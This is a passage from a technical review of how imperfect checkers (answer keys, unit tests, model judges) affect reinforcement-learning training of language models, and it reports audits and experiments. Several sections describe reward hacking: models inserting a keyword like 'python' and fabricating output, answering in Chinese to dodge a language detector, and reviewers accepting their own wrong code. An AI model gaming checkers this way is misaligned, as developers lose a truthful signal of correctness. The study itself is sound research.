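| The right result appeared without a derivation | Writing x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
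| The model assumed something unproven | Taking a triangle to be equilateral because that turns out to give the largest area | 18 |
| An error did not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these are real mistakes, while others are gaps in a proof that the question may not have asked for. Audits also treat minor errors differently, which alone makes their rates hard to compare. Wang and colleagues let their graders overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues counted such errors as a separate category.

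Mang and colleagues then tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers through wrong reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet 11 of 26 and o4-mini 12 of 25. These rates are not typical, because the team had picked questions that were unusually prone to the problem: every right answer from its own small model had come from wrong reasoning.

Answers that appear without a derivation, which Mang and colleagues call *miracle steps*, may come from memory. The team made the small model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of bad reasoning. Memorization would explain the difference, though the team says the link is only a correlation. An answer-matching checker would keep rewarding a memorized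 answer because it matches the key every time, even though it doesn't help the model solve a new problem.

### Rewarding the steps

*Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether the final result is right, and *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Uesato and colleagues found that the two led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. They recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise, especially when the reasoning itself must be right.

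Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, got a different result on the harder MATH problems, where process supervision was clearly better. Their best model, which relied on a dataset of 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, solved 78% of a representative subset. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in that dataset are wrong.

Mang and colleagues replaced most of the human work with a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a grading guide for each problem, and a small model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They used these scores as rewards and compared the result with training on final answers alone. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer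 rose from 67 to 118. The team attributes this increase to longer and more detailed solutions.

Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound in this comparison, so the rewards and the evaluation may miss some of the same errors. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement, with no bias toward the newly trained model. The small scoring model was less reliable. Of the solutions with right answers that it gave a perfect 10, 17.6% had wrong reasoning.

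Models can grade reasoning too leniently, especially if they can recognize that the answer is right. In one example from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student found the correct area but left out several steps that the marking scheme required. Gemini filled in the missing algebra itself and, unlike the human grader, gave full credit. An audit that relies on such a model could miss the solutions it is meant to find, which have correct answers but inadequate reasoning.

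### Error rates after training begins

Nearly all these rates come from fixed sets of solutions, but training changes what the model writes. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers, so a checker can get worse as the model improves. In a GRPO run that Xu and colleagues followed, an average of about 20% of all attempts were correct but rejected. However, they had chosen problems with a low measured pass rate, which may have favored problems whose answers are hard to match.

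False positives can also increase when the model being checked is stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, working without an answer key, that accepted 32% of wrong solutions from a weak model and 83% from a strong one, although nobody had trained the strong model to fool it. They suspect that fixed audits also understate how often a model will find and exploit a checker's mistakes in training, but they add that no one has measured this directly.

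*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, even though the checker never changes. It also shows that the information available during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect the wrong solutions that the checker accepts. The paper proposes auditing some of the model's current solutions for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. This correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct solutions more likely, as long as it is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward for the errors.

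## Audits of unit tests, including tests written by the model

Unit tests leave more room for error than a comparison with an answer key, because they cover only a few of the inputs a program may receive. For example, a leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If a model writes a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4, the function will be right about every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong about 1900.

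Two test suites could accept this function for different reasons.

| Year | Leap year? | Faulty function's output | Missing-case suite expects | Shared-error suite expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | (no test) | Yes |

The expected outputs in the missing-case suite are all correct, but the suite has no test for a year like 1900, so it accepts both the faulty function and a correct one. The shared-error suite tests 1900, but its expected output contains the same error as the function, so it accepts the faulty function and rejects every correct one. Both outcomes can occur without the model deliberately exploiting the tests.

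The two suites affect training very differently. Suppose half of the model's samples are correct and the other half check only for divisibility by 4. The missing-case suite accepts every sample, so J is 0 and expert iteration doesn't change the mix. The shared-error suite has a J of −1, and one round of filtering removes every correct solution.

The two suites also need different repairs. Adding a test that expects "no" for 1900 fixes the missing-case suite. To fix the shared-error suite, someone has to find the bad test for 1900 and correct or delete it. Adding a correct test for 2100 would make the suite reject the faulty function, but the suite would still reject the correct function because of the 1900 test.

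### Audits of human-written suites

Researchers knew that test suites could miss cases before language models could write useful programs. Automated program repair tools search for edits that make a buggy program pass its tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches reported by three of these tools. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and most of those amounted to deleting part of the program. Removing a feature that crashes is an easy way to pass if no test checks that the feature works. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) created patches with one test suite and evaluated them with a second, independent one. Patches that passed every test in the first suite often failed tests in the second.

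*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the same problem in data for training language models. The team read a sample of programs that had passed every test for their contest problem. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. The team then made new test inputs by altering existing ones, and kept an input only if correct human submissions all gave the same output for it. With about 200 tests per problem, the figure fell to 4%.

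The AlphaCode paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are one minus precision, so they also depend on how often the model was right.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, a method for extending existing test suites. They used it to give HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 14% of the programs that passed the old tests failed the new ones. EvalPlus gets its expected outputs by running a reference solution, and the team found defects in roughly a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions.

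These audits mostly measure missing cases, since the expected outputs came from human-written programs. When a model writes the whole test, it also has to work out the expected output.

### Programs that pass their author's tests

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of producing tests for 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, solved the problems and wrote tests for them. In one version, the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. In the other, it generated random inputs, and correct reference solutions supplied the expected outputs.

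The model's pass rate on its own tests exceeded its pass rate on the official tests by up to 40% when it wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, but by at most 5% when reference solutions supplied the outputs. In the leap-year example, tests with reference outputs could omit 1900 but could not mark it as a leap year.

The design doesn't show whether shared errors account for the whole difference. The two maximums may come from different models or problems. The inputs also differed, and a model that has to work out each output may choose short, easy inputs that miss more cases.

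Shared errors probably still played a part. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the input–output pairs that models write directly are incorrect. If those mistakes were unrelated to the mistakes in the programs, they would make the tests harder to pass, but the models' own tests were easier for them. Some programs passed tests written by the same model on the hardest problems, where the model had solved nothing by the official standard. The tests did catch some errors, though, since the pass rate stayed below 100%.

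The team also looked at whether wrong programs fail in similar ways. For each program that failed at least one official test, they recorded +1 for every test it passed and −1 for every test it failed. They compared these records using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical records. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and pairs from the same model scored even higher, while human submissions varied much more.

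Two programs can score 0.8 without failing any of the same tests. For example, if each fails a different 5 tests out of 100, they still agree on the other 90. The contrast with human submissions is more informative, although people's programs may also have scored lower because they failed more tests.

Combined tests from different models exposed a wider range of errors in human submissions than one model's tests did. Giving a model a correct human solution also improved its tests, especially on hard problems, but giving it a human explanation of how to solve the problem made little difference.

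### Tests for changes to real software

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied requests to change existing software, which, unlike contest problems, are not always short and precisely stated. The requests came from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Four models wrote test suites, eight per project, using only the description of a request. The researchers ran each suite on the developers' correct implementation. If the model that wrote the suite had also produced a wrong implementation of the request, they ran the suite on that too.

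| Model | Suites that accept the correct implementation | Suites that accept a wrong one (95% interval) | Projects behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 87% (71–99%) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% (7–58%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% (22–77%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% (3–33%) | 20 |

The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, and only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the correct one. The figures for wrong implementations come from very few projects, so their intervals are wide. The figures for correct implementations come from a much larger sample and suggest that false negatives are at least as serious a problem here as false positives. Some of the false negatives may have occurred because 11% to 24% of the suites couldn't be run.

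A proper J requires both rates to come from the same requests, but the two columns cover different projects. Combining them anyway gives a J of −0.31 for Fable 5's suites and +0.26 for GLM-5.2's. The seven projects behind Fable 5's 87% are the ones where Fable 5 also got the request wrong, so they were probably harder than average, and its suites may have rejected more correct implementations on them too.

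Cuadron and Gupta came closer to this in a larger experiment on code review. They collected 109 pairs of implementations from each of ten models, with each pair containing a wrong and a correct implementation of the same request. The same ten models then reviewed all the implementations without being told which model had written each one, and could write and run tests before deciding. A reviewer's tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. The final verdicts were little better. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest J, 0.15, and still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations.

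Three of the reviewers, all OpenAI models, were much more likely to accept their own implementations than the other models', whether or not the code was correct. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of the other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of the other models'.

These errors are unusually hard to catch because the models in the study worked as agents that could edit files, run code and test their changes before submitting them. The review included only wrong implementations that a model had submitted as finished. Self-training usually filters raw samples, which contain more obvious mistakes, so a model's own tests would probably work better there.

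The study also relies on tests to decide which implementations are wrong. The developers' tests had to fail before the developers' change and pass after it, in three runs each. This rules out tests that reject the developers' own code, but not tests that miss cases. Human-written tests can also reject valid solutions. Cuadron and Gupta cite a 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken, some because the instructions were incomplete or misleading.

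### Faulty code makes the tests worse

A model often writes tests while the program it has just written is still in its context. If a program that checks for leap years returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4, the model may work out the expected output for 1900 from the program instead of the calendar, and wrongly expect "yes".

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests for 470 short programming tasks. The models worked from the task description alone, or from the description and either a correct or a faulty program. A test counted as accurate if a known correct program passed it.

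When the prompt contained only the description, about 72% of the model's tests were accurate. Adding a correct program raised this only slightly, to 73.9%, while adding a faulty one lowered it to 47.1%.

Inaccurate tests reject correct programs, but they don't necessarily accept the faulty one. In an experiment that measured how often tests do accept it, the models wrote tests from a program alone, without the description. The faulty program passed 34.8% of the tests written from it and 26.3% of those written from a correct program. The difference is larger for whole suites, which are what a checker uses. On average, the faulty program passed every test in about 30% of the suites written from it and about 18% of those written from a correct program.

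When GPT-4 wrote HumanEval tests from a description, with or without a program, at least 97% of its inaccurate tests had a valid input but the wrong expected output. The shared-error suite has the same weakness, since it includes 1900 but has the wrong expected output for it.

Seeing a faulty program reduced the accuracy of a model's tests by 17.1 points when the program came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it. The team concludes that models are less easily misled by their own code. But a model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in its tests whether or not it sees its program, in which case seeing the program would lower accuracy less. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation. The two figures are also averages over models that differed widely, some of which wrote better tests after seeing faulty code.

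More recent models show the same weakness. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. They considered only programs that ran normally, gave at least one wrong output and failed no more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they chose the one that failed the fewest. Tests that a model wrote before any code caught 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step first made no apparent difference.

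The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so those percentages are a poor guide to how many ordinary mistakes a suite would catch. The comparison between the percentages is more useful. Writing the tests first removed one source of correlated error, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

A separate study suggests why independence from the code isn't enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger a fault and a written specification of the intended behavior. The resulting suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults, again after the researchers had removed the easy ones. Even when a model is given the year 1900 and the leap-year rule, for example, it can write the wrong expected output.

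Systems such as Sol-Ver, GenX and Kimi-Dev train models to write both programs and tests, so the tests may contain the same mistakes as the programs. A developer can leave the program out of the prompt when the model writes the tests, but it is harder to prevent errors that arise because the model misunderstands the problem in the same way both times.

### Ranking by agreement

If individual tests are unreliable, a developer can look for agreement among many programs and many tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this. The model writes a batch of programs and, separately, a batch of tests, using only the task description. The method then has three steps.

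1. Run every program on every test.
2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and choose a program from the group with the highest score.

When its answers were chosen this way, one of OpenAI's Codex models solved 65.8% of HumanEval tasks with a single answer, up from 47.0%.

The leap-year function shows how agreement among functions can overcome bad tests. Suppose the model writes 10 functions and 12 tests. Nine tests cover ordinary years and are right. The other three cover 1900, and two of them wrongly expect "yes". Three of the functions are correct, and each passes 10 tests, so their group scores 3 × 10 = 30. If the other seven functions are wrong in seven different ways, each is a group of one and can score at most 11. The correct group scores highest, even though most of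 the functions and most of the tests for 1900 are wrong.

Now suppose six of the seven wrong functions check only for divisibility by 4. They pass the nine ordinary tests and the two wrong ones, so their group scores 6 × 11 = 66, and CodeT chooses a faulty function. Sampling ten times as many functions and tests from the same model would multiply both scores by about 100, so CodeT would still choose a faulty function.

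The method therefore assumes, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues state, that programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs vary enough that they rarely agree by chance. The improvement on HumanEval suggests that these assumptions held well enough for many of its tasks, but the similar failures in *Coding Triangle* suggest that they often won't, particularly when one model supplies all the samples.

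### Adding tests with trusted outputs

The AlphaCode and EvalPlus audits suggest that it is safer to have a model or a program generate the test inputs and to take the outputs from trusted solutions. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* to the contest problems that the AlphaCode team had released. A language model wrote ten input-generating programs per problem, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each program. They ran human submissions on the candidates and kept the tests on which the submissions agreed. This added 430,215 tests of correctness and 352,740 tests with large inputs for measuring speed.

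Agreement among human submissions suggests that a new test's expected output is correct, but doesn't prove it. Suppose the old tests for the leap-year task never covered 1900, so some of the human submissions marked as correct check only for divisibility by 4. The submissions will then give different outputs for the new input 1900. A rule that requires full agreement discards this test, which would have exposed the faulty submissions. A majority rule keeps the test, and the expected output is correct if most submissions are. But if most submissions share the mistake, the expected output is "yes" and every correct submission fails the test.

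When a submission marked as correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the submission may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable, so Chambon and colleagues filtered all three. They removed tests that caused too many timeouts or crashes, submissions that the new tests contradicted, and problems with few correct submissions or many false positives. They describe this as giving up recall for cleaner labels, so they accepted losing some sound tests, submissions and problems. The filtering left 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems, a loss of 78%.

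They then trained three models with the original tests and again with extra tests of correctness, and measured how many problems each model solved on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The extra tests did not improve the scores, which were 42.6% with them and 44.2% without them for Qwen 2.5 7B, 50.7% and 52.7% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and 55.3% and 56.4% for Meta's CWM 32B. These differences are within the paper's estimated uncertainty for a test set of this size.

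That is weak evidence against better tests, because both versions used problems left after the cleaning, which had already removed those with the most false positives. The extra tests therefore had fewer errors left to catch. A comparison on the uncleaned problems would better show how much harm weak tests do.

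## Experiments that put errors into the checker on purpose

Audits count a checker's errors but don't show how those errors affect a model trained on them. To study this, researchers start with a checker they trust, alter some of its verdicts in a known way and train a model on the altered verdicts. They then score the model with the original checker and compare it with a model trained on unaltered verdicts. Because they chose the errors, they can track the true FPR and TPR throughout training, which a developer with an ordinary checker cannot do.

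The errors can repeat in different ways. If researchers flip verdicts at random, the same solution may pass once and fail the next time. If they give one problem a wrong answer key, the checker makes the same mistake whenever that problem comes up, but not on other problems. If they make the checker accept every solution that contains a certain word, it makes the same mistake on every problem. Papers have reached opposite conclusions partly because the errors they introduced repeated in different ways.

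### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct, flipped them independently at chosen rates, and trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for two passes through the problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| FPR | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
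|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative, as the theory predicts. The collapse was surprisingly complete for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, and their training software gave no reward to responses over the length limit. That would have added false negatives and pushed J lower.

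The theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, random errors only slow learning. These runs can't confirm that because they stopped after 1,410 updates, when the model trained at J = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would end.

Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that accepted no wrong programs did better. This fits the theory's formula for training speed, which gives a higher speed for that checker early in training. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to the predicted speeds late in training, but those are higher for the checker that did worse.

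Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarding the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip every test result for all 16 attempts at it. Training with no flips raised the average score on 90 other problems from 0.487 to 0.890.

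| Chance of a flip | Change from training without flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stayed under one point at error rates up to 20%, but the intervals included losses of three or four points. Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a safe error rate. At a 50% error rate, where J is zero, the average score was 0.355, and scores varied greatly between runs.

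Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so a correct attempt loses what it would have gained. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its unflipped value, or 60% of it when p is 20%. The model trained on each problem about 33 times. With a 20% flip rate, about four in five of those times pushed it in the right direction, whereas a faulty test in a real test suite would push it the same way every time.

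Flipping results separately for each attempt lowered the final score more than flipping them for a whole group. With separate flips at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without flips and 0.871 with whole-group flips at 30%. The 0.863 is based on only two runs, but the team's other model, GLM4 9B, showed the same tendency. The reported tolerance of 20% therefore applies to whole-group flips, which are a milder kind of error.

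Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. A false positive turned every failed test in the group into a pass, and a false negative turned every pass into a failure. In both cases all the attempts got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Swapping the two rates therefore made practically no difference to training signal overall. For this reason the current version of the paper expresses no general preference for precision over recall. It also doesn't claim robustness to persistent bias.

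Some of the improvement may have little to do with programming. The team never corrupted the penalty for an attempt without a code block, so the model still learned to produce one at a 50% flip rate. Early in training, the model also often ran out of space before finishing its answer. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from finishing answers and how much from writing better programs.

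The same study also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even though it recognized over 90% of the passing results. Each figure comes from one run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

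Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported an even higher tolerance on mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*. Zhu and Kang (2026) write in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the model in the earlier paper still improved greatly when up to 40% of rewards were randomly flipped. J is 0.2 at that rate, so the result fits the theory. Zhu and Kang object that it tells developers little, because a rule-based checker always gives the same answer the same verdict.

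### Wrong answer keys

If the correct answer to a problem is 10 but the key is 12, the checker rejects every correct solution and accepts every wrong one that ends in 12, so one mistake in the key causes both false negatives and false positives. On this problem TPR is 0 and J is −FPR, which is never positive. Training on the problem again doesn't average the error out.

The false positive rate depends on where the wrong answer key came from. If the key is a random number, the model will rarely produce it, and the checker will reject nearly every answer. If it is a mistake that the model itself often makes, the checker will often reward that mistake.

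*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that wrong answer keys are almost harmless. The team used incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as keys for a set of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a model trained on these keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys, according to Zhu and Kang.

Zhu and Kang read 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. These were false negatives of an answer-matching checker, and they had ended up in a dataset meant to contain only wrong keys. Some of the problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to match an equivalent answer written in different notation.

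To clean the dataset, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and removed every key that matched one of them. A second model looked for equivalent answers that the automatic comparison had missed, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the keys, leaving 12,769 problems. This could also have removed some keys that were wrong, but that would only have made the dataset smaller.

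After this repair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate when trained on wrong keys than when trained on correct ones, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME problems and 8.5% on problems from the AMC, another American contest. This loss was not visible in the rewards during training, which were on average 149% higher with the wrong keys because those keys were mistakes that the model was already inclined to make.

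The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the keys wrong, including the forward correction from Cai and colleagues, which they supplied with the true error rates. All five ended 3.1% to 7.3% below standard GRPO with correct keys. The forward correction assumes random errors, but the errors from a wrong key are not random.

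Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 were worse as answer keys than the model's own mistakes, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its accuracy before training. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a checker that rejects every attempt, so rare accidental matches may explain the drop. GRPO gives a lone accepted attempt a very large advantage, however strange its reasoning.

Zhu and Kang also looked at errors that people had made. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 sampled examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries. They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a separately corrected test set when trained on the original examples. This is probably the best evidence here about ordinary data, because nobody added the errors on purpose.

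### Improvement from uninformative rewards

Even if the wrong answer keys really are wrong, another difficulty remains. Some models improve when the reward contains no information about correctness. According to Zhu and Kang, *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reported gains of up to 24% on MATH-500 from wrong keys and suggested that training had brought out reasoning patterns the model had already learned. If so, a model can improve during an experiment without learning anything from the checker.

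Zhu and Kang tested this by rewarding any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong. This did as well as training on wrong answer keys, or up to 5.6% better. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that training can tolerate wrong keys. The box reward is a more informative baseline, and by that standard the model learned nothing useful from the wrong keys.

A model can also score better by varying its answers less. Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without further training, got 20.6% of arithmetic problems right at the normal level of randomness and 53.3% with less random sampling. Training often makes a model's output less varied, whatever the reward, so it could produce part of the same gain. Zhu and Kang's results fit this explanation, since their model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem but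 solved up to 6.1% fewer problems with several attempts.

### Errors that follow a rule

Egashira and colleagues studied checkers that make the same kind of mistake on every problem. They chose sums such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133 because a program can generate any number of them with correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four attempts per problem and no repeated problems. On these problems, both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the true checker.

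The team then gave the checker one of these faults:

- It flips verdicts at random, either for correct answers or for wrong ones.
- It rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas or, in a separate run, correct answers that lack it.
- It rejects every answer written in English.
- It accepts wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value.
- It accepts every answer that contains a certain word.
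- It accepts every answer whose length falls in a certain range.

The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved per attempt after training.

| Fault | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85% | 93% |
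| Rejects correct answers without the formula marker | 85% | 85% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 67% | 51% |
| Accepts every answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts every answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse.

Random errors and systematic false negatives caused a *delay*, meaning that accuracy rose more slowly but ended near the level reached with the true checker. The model can get around a systematic false negative by changing whatever triggers it. When the checker rejected answers in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at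 arithmetic.

"Delay" understates the effect in some of these runs. OLMo's final accuracy was 14 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. A longer run might have closed the gap, but the team lowered the learning rate on a fixed schedule, so a model that started slowly might not have had time to catch up.

In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stops at a lower level. When the checker accepted near misses, the models soon learned to get close to the true value. By about step 50 the checker accepted nearly every attempt, so the advantages were zero and the models had no training signal left.

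In a *collapse*, accuracy falls; in the "python" runs, it fell almost to zero. Each keyword's outcome was the same in three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Some systematic false positives only delayed training. When the checker accepted answers of a certain length, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3, apparently because the models had trouble producing answers of that length. A range around 300 tokens was easier to exploit because answers tended towards that length anyway.

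### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Either keyword guaranteed a reward, so the difference came from what else the models wrote. With "Certainly", they started with the word and then mostly worked out the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program and then made up its output. In one example the correct answer was 79.637, but the made-up output led to −33.054.

Under the "python" rule, an ordinary attempt at the sum earned a reward only about 20% of the time at the start, while an attempt with made-up output earned one every time, so training favored making up output over doing the arithmetic. Adding "Certainly" to an ordinary attempt also guaranteed a reward, but the model could still do the arithmetic.

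Runs in which the keyword worked only some of the time support this explanation. When "python" triggered a false acceptance 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and training worked almost as well as with the true checker. An ordinary attempt can eventually succeed about 90% of the time on this task, which is higher than both rates.

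Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers are dangerous using the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the attempts that contain a trigger. For example, if two of four attempts at an arithmetic problem are correct, each correct attempt has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in the two correct attempts, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

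To test the measure, the team collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted every answer containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the main patterns.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned to write |
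|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Correct sums that use the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Correct sums that use the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | The instructions, over and over |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct sums without the phrase |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct answers, and accuracy then plateaued. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if it was common at the start. If it was rare, it usually disappeared, because most correct answers didn't contain it and their rewards outweighed the few false rewards.

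The measure has limited use as a warning because a developer needs a true checker and knowledge of the trigger to calculate it, and anyone who knows the trigger could fix the fault. The results may also not carry over to other models. When the team started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, "python" did no harm because the model never wrote the word. But a tolerance for near misses, which had caused only a plateau in the other models, caused a collapse at most of the settings tried.

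Faults can also interact. When one checker both rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed because its Chinese answers didn't contain the word.

### A stricter checker with a worse result

In one case among the tolerance runs, lowering the checker's initial FPR made training worse. The original checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true value. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept near misses that were too high or too low, but not both. The new checker accepted only some of the wrong answers that the original did, so its initial FPR was lower. The FPR still rose to nearly 1 during training, and final accuracy was lower than with the original checker, especially for OLMo.

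Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's answers usually vary by a few units. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, answers centred on 100 are the most likely to pass, because 100 is in the middle of the range. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, answers centred on 100 fail whenever they come out slightly low, while answers centred on 105 nearly always pass. The one-sided checker therefore rewards overestimating. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that such a checker pushes the model towards systematic over- or underestimation.

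### Using the true checker occasionally

It may be practical to use a true checker at only some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and the true one. In the runs that had reached a plateau, using the true checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In the "python" runs, this only slightly slowed the collapse, but using the true checker at every second step prevented it.

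In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted every attempt, so the training steps that used it had no effect, and all further learning came from the steps with the true checker. A developer who watched only the faulty checker's FPR would have seen it rise to 1 and might have thought the repair had failed.

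### Where the experiments disagree

The results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* are closer than their titles suggest. With 10% errors, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points on programming, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5% on mathematics. Zhu and Kang emphasize a loss of 8% to 10%, which occurred when every answer in the key was wrong.

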